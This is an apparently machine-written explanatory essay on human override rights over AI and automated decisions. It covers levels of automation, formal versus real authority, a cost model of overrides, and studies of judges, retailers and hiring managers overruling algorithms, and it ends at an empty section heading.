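# Override rights over AI decisions: who may overrule an automated system, when, and how fast

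## What an override right is and the two ways it can fail

An override right is a person's recognised power to stop, change or undo what an automated system has decided. A pilot who disconnects an autopilot uses one, and so does a judge who departs from a computed risk score. The power comes from a law, a contract, a staff rule or the design of the machine, so someone who unplugs a machine without permission is not exercising an override right.

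The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) to mean that at least one person monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The override right is the power to intervene, which a person who monitors the system may not have.

Take a bank whose AI system freezes payments that look fraudulent. Members of its staff may release a frozen payment.

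So far this describes very little of the right. To pin it down, one has to ask four questions.

- **Who may use it?** The person who holds an override right over individual decisions is the reviewer, whatever the job title. At the bank this could be a call-centre clerk or a senior fraud investigator. The customer may be able to ask for a review without being able to release the money.
- **On what grounds?** The bank may let reviewers act on their own judgement, or only on listed evidence such as a confirmed identity.
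- **Within what time?** Latency is the time between the machine's decision and the moment a human override takes effect. It includes the hours in which nobody has opened the case.
- **With what effect?** A halt stops a process before its outcome is complete, and a restart sets a stopped process going again. A change puts a different outcome in place of the machine's. A reversal undoes an outcome that has already taken effect.

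The power to release a frozen payment lets staff correct a mistaken freeze, but it doesn't help when the AI lets a fraudulent payment through. Staff would then need the power to halt payments in transit or recover the money afterwards.

### The loop and the levels of automation

Public debate mostly uses cruder terms. A human is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until a person approves, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. "The loop" is the decision process. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a law article that uses the phrase interchangeably with "algorithmic decisionmaking process".

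Whether a person is "in the loop" depends on where people choose to draw the loop. The military-ethics text *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot is in the loop if it means the decision to launch, but out of it if it means the missile's flight to the target, because the missile guides itself. A bank manager who approves the fraud threshold once a month is likewise in the loop for that decision but out of it for thousands of others. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests dropping the "loop" phrases for autonomous weapons because they falsely imply continuous human oversight.

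Sheridan and Verplank (1978) devised a finer scale, with ten levels of automation, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how operators and computers might divide the work of controlling remote undersea vehicles. The table follows a simplified version that Inagaki (2003) reproduces in *Adaptive Automation*. The right-hand column shows what each level implies when the person does nothing.

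| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
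| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action has already happened, perhaps unnoticed |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects the case | The action has already happened, perhaps unnoticed |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The action has already happened |

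The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for override rights. Level 6 creates a veto window, a fixed period in which a person can stop a decision before the system carries it out. If the reviewer doesn't respond because they are overloaded, distracted or asleep, the action goes ahead at level 6, whereas at level 5 it would be blocked. Inagaki therefore treats level 5 as the highest level at which humans have final authority.

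Inagaki's example of level 6 is a ground-collision system for combat aircraft. The computer warns the pilot to pull up, and does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes control and flies the manoeuvre itself.

A veto window can save time. Inagaki reports that he and two colleagues used a computer simulation of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant to compare levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6, which has the veto window, gave the shortest expected time to finish the tasks, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operators. The best level for this procedure therefore depended on whether the designers wanted to save time or reduce mental load.

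A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system. Inagaki separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each can be automated to a different level. For example, a US National Research Council committee on air traffic control favoured high automation for gathering and analysing information but wanted human controllers to make most of the decisions.

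Shneiderman (2020) makes the more basic objection that a single line from human control to computer autonomy implies that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman instead treats them as separate dimensions that can both be high. For example, the bank's AI might freeze thousands of payments without asking anyone, while any trained clerk could release one within a minute.

### Formal and real authority

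The table doesn't show whether the person's judgement affects the outcome. A clerk at level 5 must approve every decision but might approve them all without reading them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over some of a company's decisions but often little control over its board.

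Their model has a boss and a subordinate who look into possible projects. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. The boss's favourite project earns her B. The subordinate's favourite earns her αB on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Investigating costs her g(E). Her expected payoff is

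E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The first term covers the cases in which she is informed and picks her own favourite project. The second covers the cases in which she knows nothing and the subordinate knows everything. Her best move is then to accept his proposal, because it is worth something to her on average, while a blind choice could give her a terrible project. Rubber-stamping, which means approving decisions without examining them, can therefore be sensible for each decision taken alone.

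The two kinds of authority can differ widely. If, for example, E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, the boss has formal authority over every case, but the boss's own judgement settles only 10% of them. The subordinate's judgement settles 81%, and in the remaining 9% neither knows enough and nothing happens.

When a person reviews an AI system's decisions, the reviewer is in the position of Aghion and Tirole's boss and the system is in the position of the subordinate. Two of their causes of lost control, overload and urgency, apply easily here. Their worry that a subordinate whose boss keeps overruling him will stop making an effort fits less well, because software has no morale. Their model also leaves out a problem, since the boss in it investigates for herself. Tony Bader, a technology executive, points out in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that an AI system has often ranked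 the options, summarised the evidence and set the default before anyone clicks "approve". Even a diligent reviewer may then know only what the system put on the screen.

The EDPS gives two British cases, one on each side of the distinction. In 2017, police in Durham began using a tool that rated people's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the rating. The EDPS attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. That may well be right, but frequent agreement is weak evidence for it, because officers who studied every file and found the tool correct would also have followed the rating often.

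The other case is the algorithm that England's exam regulator used in 2020 to standardise school grades. It gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group existed, but it lacked even the formal authority to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The practical test in *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) is whether human choices actually shape the outcome. A doctor who disputes an AI diagnosis must be able to revise it, and the revision must take effect.

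### Two ways to fail

For example, a clerk in a housing office might have the right to overrule the score that ranks applicants. She handles sixty files a day. Accepting a score takes one click, while overruling it takes a written justification and a conversation with her manager, who will remember it if the score turns out to have been right. The EDPS names fear of this kind of consequence as a reason why operators hold back. In four years she has never overruled a score, so the scores are final in practice. When a typing error in an income field moves a family to the bottom of the list, they receive a letter assuring them that an officer has considered their case.

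Suppose a sensor on a packing line halts the belt when a hand comes near the cutter. Dust sets it off forty times a shift, so the staff have learned to press "resume" without looking, and one afternoon somebody presses it while a colleague is reaching in. The staff had come to treat the engineers' safety stop as a soft warning, one that the person facing it can dismiss and carry on. Restarting the belt with a colleague's hand near the cutter was a false override, which replaces a correct machine decision with a wrong one.

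The obvious remedy for one failure can worsen the other. A compulsory form before every restart might have saved the packer's hand, but the clerk already has to fill in a form to object, which is part of why she never does. Making the machine harder to overrule is therefore poor advice for the housing office, just as strengthening human control is poor advice for the packing line.

Counting overrides does not by itself reveal either failure, because the appropriate number depends on how accurate the system is. Very few overrides are appropriate for an excellent score, and many for a sensor that is wrong thirty-nine times in forty. Detecting either failure requires knowing how often the person and the machine were each right.

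### Who should have the last word

People disagree about where authority over AI decisions belongs. One view is that a human must always have the last word. Brown and Yamoah (2026) defend this view in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* for AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, where some tuberculosis programmes use software to read chest X-rays because radiologists are scarce. They want no AI system to produce a clinical outcome that is "final and unreviewable". They say that before buying a system, a hospital should ask whether a patient or clinician can stop its output from taking effect until a human has reviewed it. If not, they would reject the deployment, however accurate the system is.

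Their reason is accountability. A clinician who endorses a diagnosis answers for it, but when no one reviews the diagnosis, a patient whom the software wrongly clears has nobody to turn to. However, a right to human review requires someone who can do the review, and clinics use the software because such people are rare. Brown and Yamoah leave the feasibility of override pathways in poorly resourced clinics to future research.

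Governments make similar promises for high-stakes decisions. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), commits the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Liu and Xu would give humans the final decision only in high-risk tasks such as surgery, and let AI handle routine work such as data entry by itself.

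Michael Santoro, a management professor, thinks this is the wrong approach in high-stakes cases. Writing for the Modern War Institute, he argues that people should exercise authority through a system's design and limits set beforehand, because overrides in the moment are unreliable, especially under time pressure. His example is a white van in a combat zone where vague intelligence has linked a threat to a vehicle of that kind. Any rule for acting on that intelligence trades missed threats against harm to innocent people. Santoro wants commanders and lawyers to settle that trade-off in advance. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of second-guessing single decisions.

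One objection is that war keeps producing situations no designer foresaw. Santoro replies that a stressed operator will hardly handle them better than a model. He may be right, but that is a reason to distrust both. His argument also explicitly assumes that the operator has no more information than the system. It is much weaker when the reviewer can find out more, as a bank clerk can by phoning the customer.

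Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), one of whom helped invent the ten levels, take a third view in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*. They call the rule that humans must have final authority "context-dependent" and want authority to pass between person and machine according to the time available and what each can do.

Their argument starts with a driver who has not noticed that the car ahead is braking hard. A computer can warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. The chance that a warning prevents the crash is the product of three probabilities: that the computer detects the danger, that it correctly detects the driver's inaction, and that the driver responds in time. Automatic braking needs only the first two. If these are, say, 95% and 99%, and 80% of drivers respond in time, the warning prevents about 75% of crashes and automatic braking about 94%. But if the computer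 mistakenly detects danger on a safe road, automatic braking can get the car hit from behind, while a warning would only annoy the driver.

Inagaki's earlier mathematical model of aircraft take-off shows authority passing from pilot to computer within seconds. When an engine-failure alert comes on, the pilot has a second or two to decide whether to stop. The rule is to abort below a critical speed and to continue at or above it. The model gives the decision to the pilot when the aircraft is far below that speed, and to the computer when the aircraft has almost reached it and the pilot may hesitate. In between, who decides depends on the situation.

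People do not accept every such transfer. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that stopped them from changing lanes into the path of a faster car, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. This system was a hard block, meaning the driver could not override it. The computer in these experiments made no mistakes, so drivers on real roads might well be more reluctant.

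Inagaki and Sheridan suspect that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. As a compromise, they suggest a steering wheel that stiffens when a lane change looks dangerous but gives way if the driver pushes harder. The driver then makes the final decision, though how hard the push should be still has to be settled.

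## Working out whether human overrides improve the outcome

How hard drivers should have to push to override the system depends partly on how often those who do so are right. Any override right improves results only if the errors people correct outweigh the errors they introduce.

### The net gain per case

Suppose a reviewer looks at one machine decision. With probability e the machine is wrong. The reviewer corrects a wrong decision with probability h, which gains an amount Lw. With probability 1 − e the machine is right, and the reviewer spoils a right decision with probability f, which loses an amount Lr. The review itself costs c, mostly in staff time. If the reviewer leaves the decision alone, the outcome is the same as it would have been without a reviewer. Compared with letting the machine decide alone, the average net gain per case is therefore

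e·h·Lw − (1 − e)·f·Lr − c.

The first term is the value of the corrections, and the second is the damage from false overrides.

In an example with invented figures, the bank's AI freezes 1,000 payments, of which 700 are legitimate, so e is 0.7. That many false alarms can make sense if a wrongful freeze costs the bank £20 and a successful fraud costs it £1,000. Staff release 80% of the legitimate payments and 10% of the frauds, so h is 0.8 and f is 0.1. The table leaves out the cost of review.

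| Frozen payments | Staff release | Staff leave frozen | Effect of the releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 legitimate | 560 | 140 | Gain of £11,200 |
| 300 fraudulent | 30 | 270 | Loss of £30,000 |

The staff have lost the bank £18,800, or £18.80 per case, even though 560 of their 590 releases (about 95%) were correct. This is because one released fraud cancels the gain from fifty correct releases. A manager who checked only how often releases were correct would think the staff were doing well.

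To find out how careful the staff would have to be, set the net gain to zero and solve for f:

f = (e·h·Lw − c) / ((1 − e)·Lr).

With c still at zero, this is £11.20 divided by £300, or about 3.7%. Staff who release more than about one fraud in 27 cost the bank money. If each review also costs £5 in staff time, the limit falls to about 2.1%.

Now suppose the bank improves its AI, so that only 350 of every 1,000 frozen payments are legitimate. The break-even rate falls to about 0.9%, and the same staff, working as before, lose £59,400 because they have fewer legitimate payments to release and more frauds they might release by mistake. Overrides that help when the AI is poor can therefore do harm after it improves, even if the reviewers are as good as ever.

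The answer also depends on values someone has to choose. If a wrongful freeze costs £54 instead of £20, the original staff roughly break even. A customer whose house deposit is stuck would put the cost far higher, though the bank bears only part of it. A bank may also want a person in charge for accountability even if the sum is negative, and the formula then gives the cost of that choice.

Averages can also hide useful overrides. If the same staff handled only small payments, where a fraud costs £50, they would gain £9.70 per case. The frauds that the AI never froze are a separate group, with their own values of e, h and f.

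A bank can estimate h and f by giving its staff test cases whose answers it already knows. Researchers who study real overrides can rarely do this, so they have to work out what would have happened if nobody had overruled the machine.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

The most detailed attempt to work out whether overrides improve outcomes is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studied judges' decisions to release or detain defendants before trial in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of a new arrest and on the risk of missing a court date, then recommends release or detention. By law the judges may consider only these two risks, together called "pretrial misconduct", so researchers have an unusually clear measure of success.

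The data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. Judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended for release and released 54% of the people it recommended for detention.

Some judges accept more risk than others, and their release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but releases more people does exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

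A bigger problem is that the algorithm would have released some defendants whom a judge detained, and nobody can observe whether they would have committed misconduct if released.

Random assignment helps here. The court staffs its shifts by rotation, so defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random, and every judge sees a similar mix of people. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among those they release is close to the true rate for everyone below that score, including people a stricter judge would have detained. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for different score cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

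On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although the margin of error on that figure is wide.

One comparison is especially unflattering. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. The estimate for releasing everybody is 14.7%. The judges had detained about one defendant in six, and the people they let out were still slightly riskier than the average arrestee. (Releasing everybody would still have meant more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free.)

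Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges might have been pursuing some other goal, such as preventing violence even if it meant more missed court dates. They did this by counting only violent crime, and then by weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society. With the cost weighting, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. This seems to be more than luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their results in the second half. Still, the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the good ones reliably.

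The better judges are also hard to identify from their CVs. Experience, party and a law degree made no significant difference, and neither did how often a judge overruled the algorithm. Only a career in law enforcement mattered, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

The better and weaker judges treated the facts behind the score in almost the same way but differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors that do predict it, such as a perceived threat to the community. In a survey, they also put far more importance on demographic factors such as race. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's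 finances.

The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to individual cases. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rates dropped by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though such a case provides almost no information about later defendants. The better judges' rates hardly changed.

The better judges more often attached conditions to release, such as drug treatment or supervision, so some of their advantage may come from preventing misconduct instead of predicting it. That would still be a good reason to let them decide, but preventing misconduct is a different skill from spotting the algorithm's errors.

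### Overrides in shops and hiring

A company can avoid much of this statistical work by running an experiment that lets some overrides through and blocks others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, report on one at a car parts retailer where merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. Their overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining ones. A plausible explanation is that the tool had little sales history for the newer parts, while the merchants knew something about where demand was heading.

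*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two much bigger experiments run by Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, usually every week. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, can replace it with a deeper discount. They know about fashion trends that are hard to turn into data, but they always propose the same discount in every country, even where demand differs.

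To limit the risk to its business, Zalando restricted the first experiment to overrides it expected to go badly. Its software can forecast the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. The company ranked the overrides by the difference and took the worse half, which involved about 33,000 products in 12 countries. It then blocked the overrides for a random group of these products for 15 days. The managers did not know about the experiment, so they had no reason to change their habits.

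Blocking the overrides raised prices by 30%. Sales fell by 65%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because profit without the block was low, and for one half of the sample the estimate was negative.

In the second experiment, which covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, the company blocked every override in the treatment group for 13 days, whether it expected an override to go well or badly. Among products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. A company that looked only at this average might conclude that overrides make no difference to profit.

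Good and bad overrides were cancelling each other out. When the researchers split the overrides at the median predicted quality, blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, but this effect was not statistically significant. So the company could do better by blocking only the overrides predicted to be poor than by allowing or banning all of them.

Huelden and colleagues suggest why it can make sense to use a machine's forecast to decide when people may overrule the machine. The pricing algorithm works under safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, which sometimes stop it from choosing the price with the best forecast. A manager can go beyond those limits. If the manager's price also has the better forecast, then the manager's judgment and the forecast, two fairly different sources of evidence, both support it.

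I'm cautious about the size of these effects because neither experiment lasted much longer than two weeks. Higher prices leave more clothes unsold, and a shop may have to clear them at a loss later in the season.

Hiring is harder to test in this way, because few employers would let chance decide whether a manager gets their preferred candidate. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) used differences between managers instead. They studied 15 firms that recruit for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to call-centre work or data entry. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

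Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant ahead of a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. If managers overrule the test only when they know better, those who make more exceptions should end up with better workers.

Instead, across 445 managers, a one-standard-deviation increase in the exception rate was associated with stays that were 6% to 7% shorter. Length of stay was the researchers' main measure of quality. It matters a great deal to these firms because workers spent their first several weeks in paid training, and the median stay among those who had left was 99 days.

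For six of the firms, the researchers also had data on output per hour, so they could check whether managers were giving up loyalty to get faster workers. They found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

Managers passed over some applicants at first and hired them in a later month, which allows a further check. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, these greens stayed about 14% longer and these yellows about 12% longer. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired before them was only 4%, too small to distinguish from chance.

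The main weakness is that Hoffman and colleagues could see who started work but not who received an offer. A manager whose green applicants all took other jobs looks the same in the data as one who ignored the test. The result held among groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely but still possible.

### A trial in which the judge did better

Some evidence favours human decision-makers. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and found that replacing the judge with an algorithm would have made decisions worse.

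The trial covered 1,891 arrests. In each case the judge either required cash bail or released the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment used age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person would miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turned these estimates into a recommendation, which the judge saw in a randomly selected subset of the cases.

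The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

The algorithm never decided alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to calculate a range for how well it would have done. In 21% of the cases where the judge was not shown the algorithm's recommendation, the algorithm recommended cash bail but the judge released the person on a signature bond. The researchers knew how those people behaved, so they could count how many would have faced bail needlessly. In another 9%, the judge required cash bail but the algorithm recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond, so the calculation allows for every possibility, from all of them behaving well to none.

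Even with this uncertainty, the algorithm came out harsher, and would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail with no significant difference in the number of risky people it missed. Its overall error rate for violent crime was also clearly higher. Only about 5% of the people in the trial committed a new violent offence, so a harsh rule makes many mistakes for each one it prevents.

How much this matters depends on how bad each error is relative to the other, as in the bank example. For violent crime, the data favour the judge if one unnecessary bail decision is at least 0.35 times as bad as one missed offender. Someone who thinks a missed violent offender is ten times as bad as unnecessary bail would not get a clear answer from this trial. But the data did not clearly favour the algorithm at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

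Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts about each arrestee to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and told it to act as a Dane County judge. It too was harsher than the human judge and made more errors overall. This is weak evidence about current AI, because Llama 3 is far behind the models of 2026 and was given only a short list of characteristics for each person. The researchers describe the whole analysis as an illustration of their method, because it uses interim data from the trial.

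### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The two bail studies conflict less than they seem. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, so their comparison doesn't test whether the algorithm's cutoff is too strict. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's actual recommendations, including the effect of the cutoff. In Dane County the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge, deciding without it, imposed bail in about 25%. An algorithm could rank people by risk better than a judge and still make worse decisions because its designers put the cutoff in the wrong place.

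If reviewers keep overruling the system because it is too cautious in the same way, moving the cutoff may be cheaper than paying people to correct it case by case.

The judges may also have differed in skill. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the same judge made the decisions in both arms of their Dane County trial, and that judge might have been good at the job. Data from a city with 62 judges give a much better idea of the typical judge.

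Whether an override improves a decision also depends on what the reviewer knows. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal justice, sets this out in simple notation. The machine predicts from recorded facts, X. The judge can use both X and U, relevant facts that the machine lacks, but is also exposed to ε, noise such as tiredness or a misleading impression. Overrides based on U can improve a decision, while those based on ε make it worse.

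In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges probably had little private information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. Zalando's managers had more private information, but they discarded some of the information the machine had by setting the same discount everywhere. Private information therefore isn't enough to improve the outcome if the override discards useful information the machine already had.

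The bank can sometimes create private information, for example by having staff phone the customer before releasing a payment. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this adds £4 to the cost of each case and cuts the share of frauds they release from 10% to 2%. With the original AI, there is now a net gain of £1.20 per case (£11.20 − £6 − £4) instead of a loss of £18.80. With the improved AI, the same calls lead to a loss of £11.40 per case, so staff would need a still more reliable check or some way of choosing which payments to review.

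Better machines may also shrink U. Most of the risk tools in courts are fairly simple statistical formulas, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. A common measure of such tools is the chance that they score a random person who goes on to misbehave higher than a random person who doesn't. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect tool would get 1. A review of six pretrial tools found values between 0.64 and 0.73, which leaves a well-informed judge plenty of room to improve on them. An AI model that could read the whole case file would leave less room. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is still little evidence on when judges' overrides help, and the studies they cover run only to 2025.

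Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. A judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Even when a released defendant commits a violent crime, a different judge usually hears the new case. A bank clerk may have a similar problem if fraud complaints go to another department weeks later.

In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied country managers at the fashion chain Zara, who set clearance prices with advice from a software tool. The tool had raised revenue by almost 6% in a pilot, but after the full launch managers often ignored its advice and kept to an older rule of thumb that focused on how quickly stock would run out.

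Zara then began showing managers the revenue measure that the tool was trying to maximise, but this alone had no significant effect. The company later added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad, and the rate at which franchise managers followed the advice rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. Following advice more often is an improvement only if the advice is good, as it seems to have been here. With a poor tool, the same feedback ought to lead people to overrule it more.

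Designing the advice around the person who receives it may also help. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a survey of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone and people with algorithmic advice. People with advice did best in only 16. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that designers usually build an algorithm as if it would make the decision itself, and pay too little attention to how people will respond.

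In an online experiment, participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions, with different groups receiving advice from different algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow its advice only when they were unsure. Participants who used it outperformed both people without advice and the best algorithm alone. Real managers who want to promote their favourites may be less cooperative, but the experiment suggests that the same reviewers can improve or worsen outcomes depending on which cases the algorithm is designed to influence.

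## Deciding who holds the right, and what the law already assigns

All 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic study had the same right to overrule the algorithm in the same kind of case, yet a few did better than the algorithm and most did worse. An employer can rarely tell in advance who will be good at overruling a machine, but it can choose who holds the right by position: the clerk at the screen, her supervisor, two people who must agree, a body outside the organisation, or the person whose money or job is at stake.

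The ratings below compare these positions by what each holder knows about the case, what they stand to lose by disagreeing with the machine, how independent they are of people who want the system to succeed, whether they are available in time, and whether they have to answer for the result. The ratings are rough, and any of them could differ in a particular workplace.

| Holder | Information | Incentive | Independence | Availability | Answerability |
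|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line operator | Sees the case and can ask questions | Quotas and fear of blame favour agreement | Low | Immediate | Personal, even where control is slight |
| Supervisor | Often reads a summary | Wants the team to meet its targets | Low to moderate | Minutes or hours | Clear within the organisation |
| Second person who must agree | Usually the same file as the first | May lean on the first person's view | Good only if the two judge separately | Requires two people on duty | Shared, so easily blurred |
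| Independent body | Case files and patterns across many cases | No stake in speed or cost | High | Days to years | To the courts or the public |
| Person affected | Knows their own circumstances best | Strong but one-sided | Free of the organisation, but a party to the case | Only if they know about the decision | Little, beyond their own loss |

The clerk who can phone the customer is the natural choice if only information matters, but her incentives favor leaving the freeze in place. If she releases a fraud, her name is on the release, whereas a wrongful freeze looks like the machine's mistake. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. A bank that wants its clerks to use the override right must also hold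 somebody accountable for wrongful freezes.

Job security also matters. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes companies that let senior staff go to pay for AI and now hire them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. They know the work well, but a contractor whose renewal depends on the manager who bought the system has a good reason not to criticise it.

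A supervisor has more standing to disagree than a clerk but usually knows less about the individual case. Supervisors are better placed to decide about the system as a whole. If freezes triple one afternoon, a supervisor can see the pattern and suspend the AI, while each clerk sees only a busy queue. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the term "human-in-command" for arrangements in which people determine a system's high-level functioning.

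### What a second reviewer adds

In the original bank example, clerks released 80% of legitimate payments and 10% of frauds, which lost the bank £18.80 per frozen payment. Suppose a second clerk, equally skilled and judging independently, must now agree to every release.

In every 1,000 frozen payments, the two clerks together release 448 of the 700 legitimate ones (64%) and three of the 300 frauds (1%). The bank gains £8,960 and loses £3,000, so it is now £5.96 ahead per frozen payment before it pays for the reviews. The second clerk reviews only the 590 payments the first one wanted to release, which brings the total to 1,590 reviews. The bank therefore comes out ahead if a review costs less than about £3.75. At £5 a review, it loses about £2 per frozen payment, far less than with a single clerk.

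The second check leaves another 112 honest customers with frozen payments. The calculation is also only right if the clerks' mistakes are unrelated, and a fraud that fools one clerk may well fool the other. If the second clerk simply confirms whatever the first decided, the bank again loses £18.80 per payment and has also paid for 590 pointless reviews. Hiding the first clerk's verdict until the second has decided helps, but both still see the same screen and could be misled in the same way.

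### Outsiders and the person affected

A court or regulator doesn't share the bank's interest in low staff costs. It can also compare thousands of cases and notice, for example, that freezes fall mostly on customers with foreign names. But it is slow. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A ruling that late can change how a company acts in future, but it doesn't help a driver who needs to get back to work right away.

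Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human control usually centres on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person being judged. A bank customer often knows things a clerk cannot see, such as why she is sending £30,000 to a stranger.

The customer would still be a poor choice for the final say over releasing a payment. A thief who has taken over her account would also press "release", and so might she if a scammer has persuaded her that the payment is urgent. It is safer to let her halt her own payments and demand a review. She can use these powers only if she knows there is a decision to challenge. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware of AI uses that affect their rights.

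### Many people to stop, few to restart

An organisation can give different parts of the right to different holders. On the packing line described earlier, anyone could press "resume". Letting everyone stop the belt but only a shift leader restart it would have made the accident less likely without making the belt harder to stop.

Simple probability supports letting anyone stop a machine but requiring more than one person to approve a restart. Suppose ten people work near a machine and each independently has a 30% chance of noticing a danger in time. The chance that somebody stops it is about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰) if all ten are allowed to, but only 30% if one person is. For restarts, requiring more people reduces the risk. If each person wrongly approves a dangerous restart 10% of the time, requiring two independent approvals cuts the figure to 1%.

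Needless stops also become more likely. If each of the ten has a 1% chance of stopping the machine for no good reason, the chance of at least one needless stop is almost 10%. That is tolerable on a packing line, where a pause reduces output by a few boxes, but not on an aircraft in flight, which cannot pause safely. The split works best where stopping causes little loss and leaves everyone safe.

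Halting a payment keeps the money where it is, but halting the AI might let every payment through unchecked or hold them all up, depending on how the bank built the system. A sensible division of override rights would let any employee halt a single payment and let trained reviewers release one, with two reviewers required for large sums. Only a few managers who know what happens to payments while the AI is off would be able to switch it off or back on.

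### The argument from accountability

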